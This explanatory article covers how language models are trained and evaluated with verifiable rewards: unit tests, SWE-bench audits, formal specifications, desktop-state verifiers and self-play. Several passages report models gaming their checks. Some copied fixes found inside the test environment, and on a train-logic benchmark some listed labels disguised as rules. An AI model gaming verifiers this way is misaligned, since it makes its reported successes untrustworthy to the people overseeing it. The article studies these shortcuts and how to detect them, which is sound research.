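The original experimenters point to clipping as the cause. With δ = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, after which positive advantages stop raising the probability but negative ones still lower it. So even with random rewards, the update favours what the model was already likely to write. By their explanation, training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on MATH-500.

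Others suspect *contamination*, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If the model had partly memorised the test, almost any training that made its output more consistent could raise its score.

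The third explanation is that the model is strong enough for its problems. Its supporters calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. On MATH-500, contamination is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but it can't easily explain gains in models that hadn't seen the test.

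Correct keys can still be useful under any of these explanations. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, rule-based rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 5.8% to 13.5% on the 2025 AIME, where memory can't have helped much, although the gain is only about two problems out of 30. Llama-3.2-3B improved as well. The same training also produced a 27-point rise on MATH-500, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning, because random rewards can produce most of a rise that size. The results in law and medicine need similar caution, since they also come from Qwen models and from a benchmark older than Qwen3. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. They recommend testing more than one family of models, using problems written after the model's training data, and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

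## Unit tests and other checks on software

A computer can check a program by running it, without comparing its code to a stored answer. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so two programs with no lines in common can both pass. A set of tests is still an answer key for the program's behaviour, because someone has to choose the inputs and expected results.

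Early benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP (both 2021) had models write short functions, which were graded with unit tests. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded those benchmarks with 80 times more tests and showed that the original tests were insufficient (Yu, Cao and colleagues, *SWE-ABS*, 2026). By then researchers were moving on to testing models on changes to large existing programs, where good tests are harder to write.

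### How a bug report becomes a task

The standard example is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where developers share code. When users find a fault in an open-source program, they describe it in an *issue*. A developer then submits a change to the code, called a *patch*, in a *pull request* that usually includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, describe how to turn this material into a task:

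1. The builders use the issue as the problem statement and restore the repository, the project's collection of code, to its state before the fix.
2. They split the merged pull request into the developer's fix, known as the *reference patch*, and the tests.
3. They install the project in a container, an isolated software environment that they can recreate for every attempt.
4. They run the tests with and without the reference patch. Tests that fail without it and pass with it are *fail-to-pass* tests, which check the fix. Tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that the fix breaks nothing else.
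5. The model receives the issue and the repository, but not the hidden tests, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch in a fresh container, discards any changes the model made to test files, and accepts the patch only if it passes every designated test.

A model's score in an evaluation is the share of its patches that are accepted. Training can use the same check to give each patch a reward of 1 if it is accepted and 0 if it is not, and GRPO can then compare several attempts at one issue the way it compares answers to a maths problem.

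The container provides much of what Go's rules do, because it can be reset and it computes exactly what each command does. The scoring is much weaker than Go's, because a developer wrote the hidden tests to confirm one particular fix.

### A leap-year function

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a model writes a function that checks only for divisibility by 4, and the function is tested on 2020, 2023 and 2024. It passes because it accepts 2020 and 2024 and rejects 2023, but it also wrongly accepts 1900. A tester who also tried the century year 2000 would still miss the error, because 2000 was a leap year.

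Tests can also reject correct programs. For example, a task might ask for a clear error when the year is zero or negative, while a test requires the exact message "Year must be positive". A program that handles every leap year correctly would still fail if its message were "The year must be 1 or later", even though the task didn't specify the wording.

A test on 1900 would expose the faulty function, but no finite list of tests exposes every faulty program. A program could pass any such list by storing the expected result for each tested input, and still return nonsense for all others. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

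A finite number of tests can prove a program correct if enough is known about it in advance. For instance, if a program is known to compute a quadratic function, its outputs for three different inputs determine the whole function. People seldom know this much about ordinary software, so tests usually provide only evidence from a sample, and the choice of sample matters. The rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year is wrong in only three of every 400 years. Ninety-two tests on randomly chosen years would miss the error about half the time, while someone who knows the calendar could find it with one test.

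Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests. A correct patch does what is required on every input the program is meant to handle. The paper describes research on two older repair programs in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When those programs searched a larger space of patches and stopped at an early plausible one, they found fewer correct repairs. The software that runs the tests matters too. One early set-up for repairing PHP, a programming language, used the patched version of PHP to help decide whether that version passed its tests.

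### Wrong patches that pass

Most of the recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. One task is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be passed as text, so the reference patch converts it, but the hidden test uses only a password that is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed without the conversion and would fail on a password stored as a number.

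Their method, SWE-ABS, looks for such gaps automatically. First, GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and adds more for any relevant lines of code that no test has run. A test can run a line without checking that its result is right, so GPT-5 also writes *mutants*, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference. GPT-5 then adds a test to catch any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that an equivalent mutant fails.

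Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on the 11,041 patches from the top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The new tests rejected at least one of these patches on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 tasks when the researchers left out the mutants.

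These rejections count as errors only if the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before computing the main result. Even without these 53 tasks, the method rejects 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, about 15%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrections. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

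Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied patches from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 Verified tasks. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write another test that the reference patch would pass and Claude's would fail. These tests reduced the pass rate to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues say that this overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks. The new tests overturned about 32% of the 425 passing patches.

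Some of these patches may be acceptable, because the audit counted any difference from the reference patch, even on inputs for which the issue requires no particular result. SWE-ABS gives a safer estimate of how often passing patches are wrong, because Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that only enforced the reference patch's choices.

### What formal specifications changed

A *formal specification* is a description of what a program must do, written in a language precise enough for mathematical proof. For the leap-year function, the specification could be that, for every whole number y, the result is true exactly when y is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. A proof that a program meets this specification covers 1900 even if nobody thought to test that year.

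Ma and colleagues produced specifications for all 500 Verified tasks in three verification systems, two of them based on the proof checker Lean. One task concerns a plotting program that cuts off part of a histogram. Its specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. These two conditions determine the box for any set of points without prescribing how to compute it.

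To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers modelled only the changed code and assumed certain properties of the existing functions it calls. They checked those assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs, and used language models to check that the modelled code matched the Python patch, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof about the whole program. The language model that wrote each specification could see the reference patch and the hidden tests, so this method needs a task that somebody has already solved.

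The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help. The ranges cover the three verification systems.

| Help given, besides the issue and repository | Tasks whose patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verification tool, with instructions to write a formal specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
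| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct specification helped considerably, and only part of the gain came from showing the model where to make the change. Specifications in structured English helped the model pass the tests at least as much as those in formal notation, so the main benefit probably came from stating exactly what the change should do.

Formal notation made a larger difference to checking. With a correct formal specification, an average of 94.2% of tasks passed both the hidden tests and the proof check. With the English version, only 80.0% passed both the tests and the search for differences from the reference patch. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. But their comparison uses two different checks. The proof compares the program with the specification, while the search compares it with the reference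 patch, which may behave in ways the specification allows but doesn't require.

When Claude wrote its own specifications, its results didn't improve. In a separate test of specification writing, between 46.0% and 61.4% of its specifications passed an audit by language models. Those that failed usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. A program can be proved correct against such a specification without resolving the issue. Most of the difficulty in these tasks was in stating what counts as success, which Go's rules define once for every game.

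### Correct patches that fail

Tests that are too strict are harder to detect than weak ones, because a patch that fails them may simply be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of how the developer had written the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

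For example, users of the code-checking program Pylint asked for type information to appear in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the developer created while making the change but which does not appear in the users' request. A patch that does the job with a differently named function fails before any of its behaviour is tested. In another task, the tests cover three bugs fixed in the same pull request, but the model receives a description of only one.

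A model can sometimes pass such tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a parameter that was not in the task description but was added in a later version of Django. Strict tests can therefore favour models whose training data included the benchmark's solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken, with five engineers assigned to each task. The faults included overly strict tests, weak tests and misleading descriptions.

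Before the audit, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, at most 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed many broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded histories, which they found inside the test environment.

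*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked only for strict tests but examined every task in both benchmarks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. The method flagged a task only if both models judged that one could. On tasks with known labels, it flagged 100 of the 112 with strict tests and 4 of the 94 without. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0".

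The percentages in these audits refer to different groups of tasks:

| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | Tasks judged faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | 59.4% of those reviewed, 16.4% of all 500 |
| OpenAI, Pro, agents with a researcher | 286 chosen by a filter | 200 | 69.9% of those reviewed, 27.4% of all 731 |
| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | The same 286 | 249 | 87.1% of those reviewed, 34.1% of all 731 |
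| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified, strict tests only | All 500 | 117 | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro, strict tests only | All 731 | 258 | 35% |

The top 30 Verified submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. The flagged tasks may simply have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening almost any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 failed patches for those tasks, 29% passed.

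The difference suggests that many of the patches rejected on flagged tasks were correct, but not every patch that newly passed was correct. One loosened test should have required a particular kind of file path but accepted any absolute path containing the word "pylint". Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gains, up to 12 percentage points per submission, as upper bounds.

### Why adding tests can reject correct programs

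A patch has to pass every test, so another test can only reduce the set of programs that pass. If A(T) is the set of programs that pass all the tests in T, then adding a test t gives

A(T ∪ {t}) ⊆ A(T).

Adding a test can never make a failing program pass. It may remove false positives, by rejecting incorrect programs that used to pass, or create false negatives, by rejecting correct ones. A test that demands only what the task requires rejects no correct program.

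Writing tests that are always fair is difficult because each test needs an expected result, and the easiest source is the reference patch. For ordinary inputs, the issue usually specifies the result. Once tests cover those, further tests tend to use unusual inputs, for which the issue may not specify a result and competent developers could make different choices. If one added test in a hundred enforces an arbitrary choice, and these mistakes are independent, 50 added tests have about a 40% chance of including at least one such test (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4).

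Loosening tests has the opposite effect, so adjusting strictness alone can't reduce both kinds of error. One alternative is to test only what the task requires, so the leap-year test could check that year 0 produces an error and ignore the error message's wording. Another is to specify the exact message in the task, which makes it a legitimate requirement but leaves the model less to work out.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues use both methods. Some language models attempt each task, and others examine the attempts to decide whether a failure came from the solver or from a flaw in the task. A repair model then rewrites the tests or clarifies the description. The 237 tasks selected for their benchmark needed 4.2 rounds of repair on average, and the researchers still excluded 35 of them after a final audit.

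On Verified, the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the scores. SWE-ABS's stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 percentage points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise a typical submission's score by up to 9 points. The errors don't cancel out in training, where a model is rewarded for some wrong patches that pass weak tests and gets no reward for some correct patches that fail strict ones.

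### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Even complete and fair tests of behaviour don't measure everything a project needs. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked at patches written by agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. It found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the Verified tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

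The sample is small. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed the tests, depending on the model. The researchers also included human-written patches known to be good, to measure how often maintainers reject acceptable work.

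daily.dev's summary of the study lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality among the reasons for rejection. Better tests could catch broken functionality, but they wouldn't notice code that works and is hard to read or maintain. A passing patch of that kind is a false positive only if the reward is meant to measure whether the change is fit to merge. METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on the agents, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Newer agents may also do better.

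### Checking the final state of an application

Much computer work produces no program to test. An agent may have to edit a spreadsheet, change a setting or move information between applications. In a simulated desktop, a verifier can instead inspect the files, databases and settings that the agent leaves behind. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, trained an agent on tasks of this kind. The agent sees screenshots and chooses actions on the screen, and the verifier R gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Every training task must satisfy

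R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1,

where E₀ is the starting state and E\* is a reference end state in which the task is complete.

The first condition prevents the agent from earning a reward for doing nothing. It would exclude a task to turn on dark mode on a computer where dark mode is already on. The second ensures that the verifier accepts at least one successful result. Fail-to-pass tests meet both conditions because they fail on the original repository and pass once the reference patch is applied.

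A bad verifier can easily satisfy the conditions. Suppose the task is to move a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday at three. A verifier that checks only for an appointment on Thursday at three rejects the original calendar and accepts the finished one, but it also accepts a calendar that still has the Tuesday appointment.

Tencent's team therefore tests each verifier on additional end states. Some are plausible but wrong, like the calendar with two appointments, and the verifier must reject them. Others complete the task in a different legitimate way. For example, an agent might delete the old appointment and create a new one, and the verifier should accept the result even if the new entry has a different internal number. The team also has separate AI agents build the task and write the verifier. The agent that writes the verifier sees the task description but not how the builder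 reached the reference state, so its verifier is less likely to require incidental details.

A final state may not show how the agent reached it. For example, an agent could open private files along the way and still leave the right final state. To choose examples for the model to imitate, Tencent's team uses a judge that follows the evidence through the whole run, but the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the final state.

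That single reward has to cover many steps, and failed runs are often longer because the agent keeps trying. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30. With an ordinary average reward of 0.5, each successful step gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failed step −0.5. The totals are +5 and −15, so the failure has three times the weight. Tencent's team averages over steps instead:

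μ = Σ TᵢRᵢ / Σ Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the number of steps in run i and Rᵢ is its reward. Here μ is 10/40, or 0.25. Successful steps get +0.75 and failed steps −0.25, so the totals are +7.5 and −7.5.

The trained model, UI-Mate-27B, fully completed 41.0% of the tasks in the team's benchmark of 100 long office jobs, compared with 23.3% for its base model. The training also included imitation of successful runs, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the final-state rewards.

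### Where training environments come from

Self-play supplies a Go program with an endless series of suitable opponents. A coding or computer-use agent has no such supply, because every new task needs a starting state, a goal and a verifier. Researchers now automate much of this work. Dobrovolskii and colleagues describe several collections:

- SWE-rebench V2 (2026) gathers tasks from real pull requests in 20 programming languages.
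- SWE-Universe (2026) checks its verifiers on the broken and repaired versions of each program and screens for shortcuts.
- R2E-Gym writes tests and task descriptions for past changes to a repository.
- SWE-smith introduces new bugs into existing repositories and reuses their tests.
- Terminal-Universe (2026) reconstructs workspaces from records of earlier agent runs and creates new tasks in them.

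CUA-Gym does similar work for desktop applications, and Tencent's team borrowed from it the separation between building a task and writing its verifier.

Introducing bugs on purpose could provide an almost unlimited number of tasks, each with a known repair, but artificial bugs may differ from those that people make. Automation can also produce too many of the tasks that are easiest to make. Tencent's team found that short tasks in a single application accumulate while long ones across several applications remain rare, so it tracks which skills the collection covers and generates more tasks for the neglected ones. Tasks also need to be neither too easy nor too hard, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task that all of its attempts solve or all of them fail.

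AI companies also buy environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes vendors that build a working copy of an application such as PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write criteria for grading the results. Others pay large sums for companies' code repositories, which contain real bugs and their fixes. A model is less likely to have already seen the answers if those repositories have never been public.

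ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese AI developers. American developers may pay four or five times more for exclusive use of a product. Environments often have bugs in the copied application or criteria that reward the wrong behaviour, and a buyer can waste a lot of computing time before finding them. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. An environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have reason to sell it to as many customers as possible while it is still useful.

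## Running code on problems without a human answer key

Buying or building environments is expensive because somebody has to establish the right result for each task. For some questions, a computer can do this alone. For example, running a program shows what it returns for a given input, so nobody needs to have solved the problem before. A model could therefore write its own problems and train on them.

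Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. One language model plays two roles, a *proposer* that writes problems and a *solver* that attempts them. A *code executor*, software that runs Python programs, checks the problems and produces the answers.

### Three problems from one program

Each problem starts from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). Suppose the program squares every number in a list and adds up the squares. For the input [1, 2, 3], it returns 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The system hides one of the three parts and asks the solver for it:

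- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and [1, 2, 3] and predicts the output. Only 14 is right.
- In *abduction*, the solver sees the program and the output 14 and looks for an input that produces it. The executor runs the program on the solver's input, so [3, 2, 1] and [−1, 2, 3] are as good as [1, 2, 3].
- In *induction*, the solver sees a short description and some input-output pairs, such as [1, 2] → 5 and [3] → 9, and writes a program. The executor tests that program on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

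Running the code checks answers exactly for deduction and abduction, but for induction it checks the program only on the hidden pairs. A program that just stores the visible results fails on these pairs, but one that adds up x·|x| instead of x² would pass if none of the lists contained a negative number.

### Rewards and filters

A right answer earns the solver a reward of 1. A wrong answer in the required format costs it 0.5, and a badly formatted response costs it 1. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

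r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. Seven successes earn it 0.125, and eight earn nothing because the problem is too easy. A problem that the solver never gets right also earns nothing, since it may be impossible. The proposer therefore earns the most for problems that the solver can only just manage. For deduction and abduction, the proposer also sees some earlier problems and is told to write something different.

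The proposer's programs must run without an error and return something, avoid packages that might harm the computer, and give the same output in two separate runs. Two runs are a weak test, because a program that returns a different value one time in ten would still pass 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this filtering. They trained a similar system to predict the outputs of programs, with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single whole number. In the runs below, the proposer's reward used the executor's answers.

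| Filter | What earns the solver its reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Matching the executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreeing with its own other answers | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Off | Matching the executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Agreeing with its own other answers | 0.002 | 0.38 |

Without the filter, Python accuracy collapsed even when the executor graded every answer. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on hidden randomness, on how Python displays decimals or on side effects, so the solver could not work out the graded answer. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, the solver graded by the executor stayed near its starting level. The rules of Go ensure that every finished game has one definite result, but designers of a training environment that uses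 Python have to enforce this themselves.

### Results by model size

Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on human-written coding and mathematics problems, and averaged the two scores to get an overall score.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | +3.2 |
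| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. The table supports this for mathematics but not for coding, where the 14B model gained slightly less than the 3B model.

The 7B model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. That model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was trained on 57,000 problems and was still better at mathematics (41.6 versus 39.1). With Llama, training on human-written mathematics problems worked slightly better than self-play. The system's "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because its base models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code.

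To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No earlier problems shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
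| Solver trained, proposer untrained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Deduction alone produced half of the gain. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came from practising on varied, checked problems rather than from learning to set better ones. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi changed the proposer's reward to peak when the solver succeeded half the time, accuracy fell by 2% (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

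Chae and colleagues also compared the trained 3B and 7B models with their base models. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem and the base models did better with many, although the difference at many attempts wasn't statistically significant. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern for training on answer keys. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't reach solutions to which the base model gives no probability. In practice, this can only mean solutions too unlikely for training to sample.

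### Verdicts about programs

The executor does several of the jobs of Go's rules. It rejects programs that don't run, computes the exact output for each input, and checks whether an answer is right. The proposer supplies new problems, which Chae and colleagues found grew harder during training.

But the executor only checks what a program outputs, and the program can be wrong about the world. If a program assumes that a congestion charge cuts traffic by a fifth, the executor will correctly calculate that 50,000 cars fall to 40,000. That result is no more evidence about real drivers than the output of a traffic simulation.

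The executor can't check what words mean either. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) reports experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with known false beliefs. Some of these beliefs were about Python, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. On problems where this matters, the model rounded the wrong way in 61% of attempts. Training on the executor's answers reduced this error, and a similar one about division, to between 4% and 19% of attempts.

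The researchers also fine-tuned the model to read "at most 5" as "less than 5". Asked how many numbers in [3, 5, 7] are at most 5, such a model answers one instead of two. When it sets a problem of this kind, it writes a program with the same mistake, so the executor also returns one. In the first round of one experiment, the executor's answer matched the misreading on all 431 problems the researchers could check.

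After three rounds of training on these answers, the model was right in at most 3% of its attempts. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, that rose to between 23% and 58%. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first result follows almost automatically from their set-up, since running a program based on the misreading can't reveal it. The correction also introduced a new error, with the retrained model counting too many numbers in 18% to 38% of its attempts on lists that didn't contain the limit.

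Similar problems arise whenever a model puts an executable problem into words. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to questions about program-generated videos, so the program can compute what happened and when. But the model still chooses the wording of the question and the wrong options, which can be ambiguous or give away the answer.

### Puzzles from a generator

People can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing programs that generate the problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes a library of more than 100 such generators, each with a verifier, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each generator has difficulty settings, such as the number of points in a graph or the degree of a polynomial, and can produce almost unlimited new puzzles at each level.

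In one experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards. It started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its success rate over 20 training steps passed 70%. It learned faster than a model that practised on all lengths from the start, and did better even on the longest words.

Such a generator works almost like Go's rules for its own kind of puzzle, but people have to write a new one for every other kind. Later collections have continued this work, including *TRON* (2026), which contains 520 environments that pose problems about images.

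### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

A verifier for generated puzzles can still check less than its designers intended, as happened with the logic benchmark on which models listed labels instead of finding a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 of the benchmark's tasks. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

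Many different rules can be correct, so the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks the resulting labels. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains ("train0 is eastbound" and so on) also passes. Some answers disguised the list as a rule. One from GPT-5 labeled a train eastbound if it contained any car from a list of individually named cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the objects. They changed train0 to t1 and car0 to c1, kept the colours and other properties, and ran the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

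| Model | Answers that passed only before renaming, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 models | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts were on harder tasks, where finding the real rule takes more work. Helff and colleagues link them to RLVR, because none of the models trained without it took the shortcut. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, did take some.

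Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check. With the usual verifier, rewards for the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, rewards for the original tasks kept rising while those for the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming check.

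Renaming removes shortcuts that depend on names. It wouldn't catch an answer that described each eastbound train in full without naming it, though such an answer would be no more useful as a general rule than one that relied on names. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many of these answers, much as the hidden pairs do in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's induction problems.

### Does the skill carry over?

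A Go program trains on the game its designers want it to win, but few people need a model that predicts the outputs of small invented programs. Training on that task is therefore useful mainly if the skill carries over to other problems.

Zhao and colleagues report that self-play on code raised the 7B coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points, while six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65. This comparison overstates the difference because four of the six started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and that version already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play still did much better than that, but it may partly have taught the model to work through a problem and state an answer, which ordinary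 instruction training also does. Self-play starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4, only 1.4 points above the instruction-trained version.

The reasons for caution about Qwen models on mathematics benchmarks apply here too. No ablation used random rewards, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the executor's answers. On the newer 2025 AIME, the 7B coding model rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one of the 30 problems to three. Llama's mathematics average rose by only 3.4 points.

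Training on generated puzzles has had similar results. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic puzzles from Reasoning Gym, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% on algebra puzzles and from 1% to 23% on geometry puzzles. Training the same model on games slightly lowered its score on ARC puzzles, which ask for the pattern behind a set of coloured grids. Training it on Reasoning Gym's mathematics puzzles raised its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by 9.7 points, but the same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by only 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, which is less than the margin of error.

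Studies that train on one subject and test on another have found transfer in some directions and losses in others:

- *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training only on code lowered mathematics scores by 3.31%. Training only on mathematics raised scores on logic puzzles by 13.35% and lowered coding scores by 3.23%.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code improved reasoning in other subjects for an instruction-trained model but could restrict it for a base model. Training on puzzles often improved mathematics and often lowered coding scores.
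- In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, while training on other subjects mostly left it at around 30%.

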